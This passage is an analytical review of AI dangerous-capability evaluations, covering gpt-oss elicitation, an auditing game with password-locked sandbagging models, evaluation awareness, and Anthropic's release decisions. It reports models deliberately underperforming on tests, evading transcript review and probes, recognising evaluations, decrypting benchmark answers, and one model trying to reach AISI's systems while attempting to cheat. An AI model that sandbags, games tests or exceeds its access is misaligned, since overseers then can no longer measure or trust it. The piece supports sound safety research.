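A tester following METR's scheme would have classed some of these failures as spurious and others as tradeoffs, repaired them or counted some of the runs as successes, and reported a higher score. OpenAI argues that gpt-oss had already had extensive training in working on its own, so a little more was unlikely to fix such habits. That is a fair reason to doubt that the fix is easy, but it is weaker evidence about whether a better scaffold would help, since a scaffold could handle time limits and reminders without changing the model. Wallace and colleagues list their simple scaffolds among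 the study's limitations.

They also considered an attacker who keeps trying, and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once. That many attempts on a live network would probably expose the attacker, but someone searching published software for flaws in private could make that many.

### What METR found when it reviewed the tests

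OpenAI asked outside reviewers to comment on the method before it finished the tests. This was a narrower form of the third-party review that METR had proposed. METR (2025) could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and did not judge whether publishing the weights was wise. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the text of METR's published review, and METR removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

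METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted 9. Six of the 17 were urgent, and METR considered five of those done. Some of the recommendations closely matched METR's own guidelines, such as the one asking OpenAI to report how many failures were refusals and how many came from a lack of ability.

The sixth urgent request was for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, threat models and safeguards together, and later that it has internal thresholds for biology, set in advance, which it did not disclose. The missing thresholds matter because o3, the model used for comparison throughout the study, had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, the error-spotting part of LAB-Bench, which METR thought might be especially important to whether OpenAI rated a model High. An earlier version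 of the test had overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

### What the estimate bounds

The study provides good evidence of what a capable team could have got gpt-oss to do in the summer of 2025, using OpenAI's methods and in the time available. Few attackers had better methods then. This evidence is a much stronger basis for releasing the model than testing only the ordinary version and assuming that nobody would modify it.

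gpt-oss could eventually do more than OpenAI's tests showed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes mundane reasons why further training can fail to bring out a model's full ability. For example, a model may do a task better in its own way than by imitating human demonstrations, or it may need more examples than the testers have. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training material was limited and contained no real-world zero-days. Published weights also stay available for years, so people who download them can use techniques invented after OpenAI ran its tests.

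Wallace and colleagues also say that combining gpt-oss with other language models could raise its scores, but they did not measure this. In a hypothetical example, gpt-oss has a 60% chance of completing the first half of a task and a 10% chance of completing the second, while another model has the reverse. Each alone would complete the whole task 6% of the time. A user who gave each half to the model better at it would succeed 36% of the time.

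The study also did not cover better-funded actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the result. The start-up intends no harm, but a novice could then download a model with far more specialised training than OpenAI's test version.

Matching o3's ability also doesn't make gpt-oss equally safe. OpenAI can watch how people use o3, block accounts and add new filters, so it would still have had those defences if tests had missed something. It doesn't have them for a model run from published weights, so such a model needs a larger margin below the threshold.

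### Yardsticks from 2025

The conclusion also depended on when OpenAI drew it. Scoring below the best closed model was reassuring because OpenAI had judged that closed model to be below High. But OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in August 2025. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cyber. An open model that scored below GPT-5.6 could therefore still be well above the High threshold.

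Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models but didn't give those models the same extra training, so they underestimated the worst that someone could do with them. This strengthens the claim that gpt-oss adds little risk, because with that training the other models would have come closer to gpt-oss or passed it. But small additions accumulate. If each new open model scores three points higher than the last, the best score rises by 30 points after ten releases, even though each release looks minor. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

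Once an open model is released, it can become part of the baseline for judging the next one. Meta's May 2026 report on Code World Model, its open model for programming, compares it with three open models from 2025. One of them is gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released because it added little. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges with ten tries at each, while the other three solved between 7 and 11. Meta concluded that its model was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risks already present.

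Relative comparisons like this can still be valid when elicitation is weak, provided it holds every model back equally. Meta tried several prompts, reported the best result, and ran ordinary benchmarks on the comparison models to check that its set-up had not damaged them, much as METR recommends with a reference model. But it gave the models only basic tools for hacking, and gpt-oss's soft refusals suggest that weak elicitation affected some models more than others. The absolute scores are even less reliable than the comparison.

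Meta also left out the further training that OpenAI had used, reasoning that a malicious user would probably not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak for a model with public weights, because one expert can remove the refusals and share the result for anyone to download. Wallace and colleagues note that people had already published such versions of many open models. Meta says it intends to explore this kind of testing.

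An outdated baseline matters less if developers also measure models against a fixed level of ability. According to UK AI Security Institute figures from 2025, open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones, so a baseline of rival models can change considerably between one release and the next. A fixed level would not change, but outsiders could check a model against it only if the developer published it, as METR had asked OpenAI to do.

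## Looking for deliberate underperformance: an auditing game with planted models

METR's repairs and OpenAI's extra training both address failures that happen because a model lacks something, such as a better prompt, a tool or more practice. A model could also fail on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe several ways a model might come to sandbag. It might have goals of its own and hide a skill that would get it restricted. A malicious developer might train it to fail dangerous-capability tests. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, for example by training a model to stop refusing, if the model learns to give poor answers instead. The researchers, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, wanted to know whether testers could catch such a model with existing methods.

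### Password-locked models

Trying a detection method on an ordinary commercial model reveals little about the method, because nobody can check whether an alarm is right or whether the lack of one means the model is honest. Testers need models already known to be either honest or deliberately underperforming, just as doctors evaluating a new blood test need patients with a confirmed diagnosis.

A password-locked model meets this need. Its makers train it to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a particular piece of text, the password. Suppose the model solves 30 of 100 problems without the password and 60 with it. If the password contains no hint about the problems, the model must have been able to solve about 60 all along. Without this check, its makers could not tell whether training had hidden the ability or destroyed it.

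Taylor and colleagues counted a model as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on at least one test by ten percentage points or more and the increase was statistically significant. Harmless models had to score within five points of the models they were made from. The researchers needed this rule because nobody has a reliable way to verify that a model has lost an ability. Two of the harmless models lost about ten points on hacking tasks during their training, so the researchers excluded that test for those two.

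### The game

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, tic-tac-toe, and 78 of the 100 hacking tasks in InterCode-CTF. The blue team received the models' weights and test results. It could compare each model with a small model that it knew to be harmless, but not with the red team's other four models, because a real tester usually has only one new model to examine.

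Two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed across many tests, while Oak underperformed only on the hacking tasks. The other three were harmless but odd. Maple, for example, sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small trusted model, padded to look bigger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them, but it had not been told how well it did in the first. A verdict counted as correct if the team put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model, or at 50% or less for a harmless one.

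| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Blue team's estimate, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Calling all five harmless would have got three right. This comparison is a little unfair because five models are too few to measure skill. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that the team exaggerated its estimates because the rules rewarded high ones.

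The kinds of mistakes the blue team made are more worrying than the number. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". If a developer had followed this recommendation in a real release decision, it would have released Cedar, which was hiding its abilities on many tests, and held back three harmless models.

The same methods had worked better in a 40-hour trial game, for which the red team made only a token effort. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the harmless ones. The final game is therefore better evidence of how testers fare against people trying to fool them than of how often they would miss a model that had learned to sandbag by accident.

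### Reading transcripts and changing the prompt

The blue team relied mainly on reading the models' transcripts and trying different prompts. People and AI agents searched the transcripts for mistakes that seemed too strange to be honest. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's. Oak often failed to use its tools properly on the hacking tasks, but the small trusted model made some similar mistakes. Oak's failures were in fact part of its sandbagging.

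The readers also found plenty of suspicious behaviour in harmless models. One AI agent thought Baobab might have aimed for its score of 49.9% on the science questions because it was so close to half. The team distrusted Yew partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew did this because it was a small model, but the team had expected it to be more capable than the trusted model.

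Prompting was no more reliable. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that should not have helped an honest model. The team expected a sandbagging model to improve much more than a harmless one. But harmless models also improved, sometimes with apparently irrelevant prompts, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than some of the harmless models.

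One prompt raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by eight percentage points, or about six tasks out of 78, and this led to the team's only correct verdict in the first phase. With so many combinations of prompt, model and test, a few gains of that size could easily arise by chance, and the team had trouble running enough repeats to rule this out. The team also tried to get the models to admit to sandbagging, but failed.

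### Reading internal activity

Between reading a prompt and producing a word, a language model computes many numbers, called its internal activity. A probe is a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score. The blue team built its probes by telling each model to pretend to be honest or dishonest and finding the formula that best separated the two cases. The team then applied each formula to the model's activity during the tests, where a high score would suggest deception.

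Probes worked on Cedar. Its deception scores were high across many tests, and the researchers later confirmed that they were lower when Cedar had the password. Taylor and colleagues think probes were arguably the most successful method of the first phase, and that the blue team would have done somewhat better by relying on them more.

The team was cautious partly because some of the harmless oddities set off the probes, and although it could see this happening, it had no clean way to correct for it. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small sample of ordinary conversations, but not when the researchers later used a larger sample. The probes didn't work at all on Oak. When the blue team told Oak to underperform, its deception score did not rise, so the team rightly ignored Oak's probe results. This check is useful because it doesn't require knowing whether the model is really sandbagging,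 but passing it would not show that a probe works on sandbagging that nobody asked for.

After the game, the researchers tried other ways of reading or disturbing the models' internal activity. Some looked promising, but by then everyone knew which models were sandbagging, which makes suspicious patterns much easier to find. AISI counts ten detection methods in the study altogether.

### Training on a correct answer

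In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct worked answer to a test question, written by a stronger model. The idea is that a model that already has an ability needs only a little training to use it, while a model that lacks the ability can't learn much from a single example.

Training on one correct answer raised Cedar's scores sharply, in every case above the level its password unlocked, and the blue team changed its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time before it could try this on Oak with the hacking tasks. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The training therefore restored the hidden performance of both sandbagging models.

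The example had to come from the right test, though. Training on one test and measuring the effect on others worked reasonably well for Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but it can miss a model like Oak that hides a single skill. Training the models to stop refusing had no effect on either. Testing a helpful-only model therefore deals with refusals, but developers can't assume it also deals with sandbagging.

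Getting a correct example may be the hardest part for the most dangerous abilities. In the game, a stronger model could supply it, but a developer testing its best model may have no stronger one, so a human specialist would have to write the example. For a range like Zero Energy, whose builders planted no route, nobody had a correct solution until a model found one. AISI, an outside tester, often cannot train the models it tests, which puts it in a position closer to the blue team's in the first phase. It may also lack the models' weights.

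### Why a higher score doesn't prove concealment

Harmless models can also improve after training. Baobab gained ten percentage points on the science questions, so the blue team continued to believe it was sandbagging. The small trusted model gained ten points on part of the reasoning test. A single example can fix ordinary elicitation problems by showing a model what format to use or how long to think. The blue team also tried several stages of training and kept whichever gave the best score, which makes any model's gain look somewhat larger than it is.

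Most models reached nearly 100% on tic-tac-toe. The opponent in that test always plays the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the training example. The gain was not evidence of hidden skill, because the training had supplied the answer.

Suppose that one model in 20 is sandbagging, and that training on a correct example raises the score of every sandbagging model by at least ten points but does the same for one harmless model in five. Out of 100 models, 5 sandbagging and 19 harmless ones would show the gain. A model with such a gain would then have only about a 21% chance of being a sandbagger. (These rates are invented, since the study was far too small to estimate them.)

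This ambiguity often doesn't matter for a capability evaluation, because the tester wants to know what the model can do and can use the higher score whatever the reason for the gain. But the size of the gain is a poor measure of how much the model was hiding. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13, so around 22 of the points from training were not part of what Oak had been trained to hide. They may still be real ability that a user could bring out with the same training.

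The reason matters more when the developer decides how far to trust the model's other results. Its score on a biology test that nobody had repeated after training would also be in doubt if the model had concealed its hacking skill, but much less so if it had only misunderstood the answer format.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on examples from the test to remove any sandbagging, and treat reliable detection as a problem for further research.

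### How planted sandbagging may differ from the real thing

Both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The trial and the final game together involved only ten models and one blue team, so the study can't provide a detection rate. All the tests had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to notice in open-ended work, such as a laboratory plan that is sensible but leaves out an important step.

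Training succeeded, but Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore this way than one that sandbags because of its own goals. The password-locked model has learned a habit, which one good example can apparently break. A model that understood what the testers were trying to do might resist the training, although nobody tested this in the game.

A model that underperformed for its own reasons could also be easier to catch than Cedar and Oak. The red team trained the underperformance directly into those two models, so they did not need to write out a plan to fail, and a tester who read their reasoning would find none. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that basic monitoring would probably catch current models underperforming on purpose. A year later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties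 that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that sandbags for its own reasons has to recognise when someone is testing it, or it would also do badly for ordinary users, who would notice. Recent models very often suspect a test. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技.

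A model that often considers whether it is being tested can't necessarily tell when it is. If it had the same thought in 90% of its ordinary work, the 96% figure for tests would mostly reflect a general tendency to suspect testing. If it had the thought in 5% of ordinary work, it could distinguish the two well enough to behave differently in each. The figure for ordinary work is therefore as important as the figure for tests. In a separate study of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use. But the models did this when prompted to, and a model might not raise the question by itself.

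Anthropic comes closer to measuring how awareness of a test affects behaviour. It examines a model's internal activity in transcripts from its alignment tests, and uses a judge model to score whether this awareness shaped a substantive choice. It did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reports neither how much the model's behaviour changed nor in which direction. The 43% could include both transcripts where awareness made the model slightly more polite and transcripts where it made the model hide a plan.

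The percentages don't form a trend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29% for Mythos Preview, but that figure counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice. AISI's 96% comes from yet another test.

To find out whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, researchers have to vary what the models believe and compare the results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts models to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work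 took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop that large in one model and not in its predecessor is unlikely to be due to chance.

All of this evidence concerns what models tend to do. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than it would in real use, leading the tester to trust it too much. In a capability test, the tester's worry is that the model will do worse than it can. Recognition alone is hardly a warning sign there, because most capability tests are obviously tests, such as a hacking task that asks for a hidden flag or a multiple-choice question about viruses. The 96% therefore isn't a sign that Mythos 5.2 concealed anything on its cyber or biology tests.

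A model may even try so hard to pass a capability test that it cheats. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. AISI once gave a model a cyber task that a configuration error had made impossible. In its persistent attempts to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage.

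### Unprompted sandbagging on cyber and biology tests

In its December 2025 trends report, AISI said it had found models that could sandbag when prompted, but had no evidence yet of models attempting it spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026). The finding covers 2025 models and is not specific to cyber or biology.

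How reassuring the absence of evidence is depends on how likely AISI was to notice sandbagging. Cedar shows that experienced people can miss a sandbagging model even when they are looking for one. But Cedar's makers were trying to fool them, and most models of 2025 wrote out much of their reasoning, where a plan to fail would probably have been visible. So the absence of evidence is fairly reassuring about those models, but less so about the models of late 2026 if their reasoning is becoming less informative.

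Developers now cover deliberate underperformance in their safety assessments. The chemical and biological part of Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has one on possible sandbagging in dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

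The higher a model scores on a test, the less ability it can be hiding there. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range every time, so it can't have been hiding its ability to complete that range, although it could have been slower than necessary. Its score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test leaves much more room for hiding, but an honest model could get the same score. Testers could train a copy of the model on one correct answer and then repeat the other questions. This would show whether the model could earn some of the missing points, but a modest gain wouldn't show whether it had been hiding that ability.

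## From test result to release decision: Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Developers must decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, while doubts like these remain. Anthropic has published much of its reasoning for two such decisions. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make biological weapons. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking.

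### Ruling an ability in or out

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set the threshold for Opus 4. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic must then apply protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these include language models that screen conversations and block dangerous biological information, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

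In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so a model that fails one is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder to pass, and a model that passes it reliably has shown a worrying ability. Rule-in tests are also harder to run because they usually need human participants.

A model may clear the first bar but not the second. The tester then can't rule the ability out, but hasn't shown that the model has it either. In that case, the release decision depends on the framework. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy required the higher level of protection for any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. If the policy had required it only for models that had clearly crossed the threshold, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with its ordinary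 safeguards on the same results.

### The planning trial

In the test closest to a real threat, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Anthropic chose the internet for comparison because it is the most accessible alternative to a language model. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

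The control group scored 25% on average. People with Opus 4 scored 63%, and people with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time, scored 42%. The uplift ratio is the model group's score divided by the control group's. Anthropic reports a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. It had determined that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

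Opus 4 was therefore below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the ability out. Anthropic was right to be cautious with groups this small. It reports the averages for Opus 4 and the control group with "plus or minus 13 points" but doesn't explain what the 13 points measure. If they are the spread between participants, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are a 95% margin of error on each average, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include the lower limit of 2.8. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

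Ho and Berg questioned the upper limit because it seems to require a score above 100%. The card offers an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two groups' averages, the model group would have needed to average 105%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, this trial could have helped rule out the ability but could not have confirmed it.

A good plan also does not show that someone could make a weapon. Every participant made critical errors. In Active Site's later laboratory trial, novices who could use Opus 4 and other leading models did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than those who couldn't. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker proxies for making a real weapon, and said it had kept a similar limit to be conservative.

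### Why Sonnet 4 got weaker safeguards

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with only its baseline protections. The card gives these results for the two models.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
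| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 clearly warrants caution. It passed the rule-in level on one virology task, and after questioning it for three days, Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon.

The case for being less concerned about Sonnet 4 is weaker. On both virology tasks, it scored in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme calls for more evaluation. Anthropic correctly observed that Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in level, but that doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities. Participants in the planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Deloitte did find Sonnet 4 about as capable as its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, so the decision may well have been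 correct. But the card doesn't explain how much weight Anthropic gave each result.

After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic chose to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that they were necessary. The test results alone therefore did not decide what happened to Opus 4. Anthropic wanted to be ready before the protections were required and to start improving them early. When it released Opus 4, it was still working out whether the model needed them, and said this takes longer as models approach a threshold. It could also remove the protections if it found they weren't needed.

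Anthropic did rule out the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help for state programmes with moderate resources. One of the tests asked for creative ideas in harmless biology. Opus 4 scored 45% on average, but 81% when only the best of its 30 answers to each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were correct. That reasoning is convincing for a novice, but a state programme would have specialists who might recognise a good answer. Anthropic treated the test as weak evidence, so this objection matters less than it would if the decision had depended on the test.

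OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It treated the model as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

### What each mistake costs

If a developer wrongly rules out a dangerous ability, it releases the model without the safeguards it needs. A developer that wrongly concludes the model has the ability pays for unnecessary safeguards and blocks some legitimate work. Safeguards added as a precaution can waste the same money and block the same work, but the developer has admitted that it doesn't know whether the model has the ability and can more easily change course.

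Suppose that needless safeguards cost c, that leaving a dangerous model without them costs h, and that p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Adding safeguards is the better choice when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (c + h)

If h is 50 times c, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance is above about 2%. A developer that started at 20% would need tests strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of about 12 before it could safely do without them. A single test that a dangerous model passes nine times in ten and a harmless one passes one time in ten would not be enough. (The costs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well.)

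Needless blocking is a real drawback of safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work. It still blocked work that could also be used for a weapon, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A month later the company said it had stopped misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, 2026).

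### Two biological thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is close to the old threshold and covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds, while CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying.

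Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to write a research report with the model's help. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

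The estimated labour saved nearly doubled in the seven weeks between the two cards, while feasibility stayed low. Mythos 5.2 is far from the threshold if that depends on feasibility, but may be getting close if it depends on time saved. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hasn't crossed CB-2, but he wants to know what number would have changed Anthropic's mind and doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

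Anthropic also seems to treat doubt differently at the two thresholds. In 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had crossed the lower threshold. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher one, CB-2, but wrote in the model's card, *Claude Fable 5*, that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

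Anthropic's policy changed between the two decisions. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, explains that the version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic later reworded the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the new wording requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the change probably made it easier to conclude that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, because significant help for a well-resourced team sounds much closer to the old wording than to the new.

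In Anthropic's defence, the public version would still have safeguards if the answer on CB-2 were wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The risk from a mistake therefore comes mainly from approved organisations, anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards, and anyone who steals the weights.

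Comparing each model only with the last one can also hide a gradual build-up of capability, as it can with open models. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect" in the Opus 4 card when discussing the creative biology test. Its 2026 reasoning is safer than comparing scores alone because it rests on particular weaknesses that a dangerous model would have to overcome. But this protects against gradual drift only if Anthropic keeps the same list of weaknesses from one model to the next.

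### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic went beyond adding safeguards and withheld the model from the public. It sent the preview to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Its Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model to find and fix flaws in critical software.

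Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that the model could often write exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, which earlier models rarely managed. It also reported that the model had found subtle bugs that went unnoticed for years in heavily tested programs. Some of the organisations with access supported these claims. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. AISI's tests on simulated networks provided independent evidence of Mythos Preview's skill at long attacks.

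Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many cyber benchmarks and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools.

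In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and treated the two skills separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The version of Mythos Preview that organisations received in April was much stronger than GPT-5.5. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version, which was about equal to it.

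The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Better models could explain this, but so could higher spending, since a company that spends three times as much on searching with the same model will probably find more flaws. Separating the two explanations would require running old and new models on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

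The curl result is weak evidence against Anthropic because other AI tools had already searched the code and may have left little for any model to find. AISLE's result depends on how much code the small models had to search, since recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a large program. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5 is also weak evidence, because two months is a short time and GPT-5.5 was worse at writing exploits.

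On balance, the evidence supports a restricted release, even though Anthropic's claim about finding flaws remains partly unproven. An attacker can start from public flaws that many users haven't fixed, so a jump in a model's ability to write exploits is dangerous by itself. The restriction gave defenders time to start fixing flaws much faster, which Epoch AI thinks they would have to do if such a model were widely available.

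Anthropic did not restrict access to models of this class for long. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with cyber safeguards and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected users. In September it released Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, accepting more false alarms. Its argument for releasing such models now depends heavily on whether the safeguards hold, which capability tests don't measure.

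### Do the reports support the companies' claims?

The most direct criticism of these reports came from Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Stein-Perlman made three complaints about what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published.

The main problem is that companies report scores without explaining why those scores mean a model is safe. OpenAI never explained why it put o3 below its High threshold despite the model's expert-level biology scores. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. In cyber, an OpenAI model solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking tasks, and OpenAI didn't state what score would have been too high. Anthropic did publish cut-offs, but Stein-Perlman calls two of them absurd: the fivefold uplift and the requirement to beat experts on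 more than 80% of the weapons questions.

The second complaint is weak elicitation. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got 0.21 from one of its models, while METR got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind raised a score on another such test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 just by counting several attempts instead of one. The third complaint is that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge how good the elicitation was.

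One reader replied that very high cut-offs may be sensible, because benchmarks don't test long memory or learning on the job and so overstate how useful a model would be in practice. This is a fair argument for a high cut-off, though not for one that is impossible to reach, and a company that holds this view should explain it in its report.

The criticism applies most strongly to Anthropic, which also disclosed the most. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial. Anthropic also published the 2.8 limit, which is why readers can dispute it.

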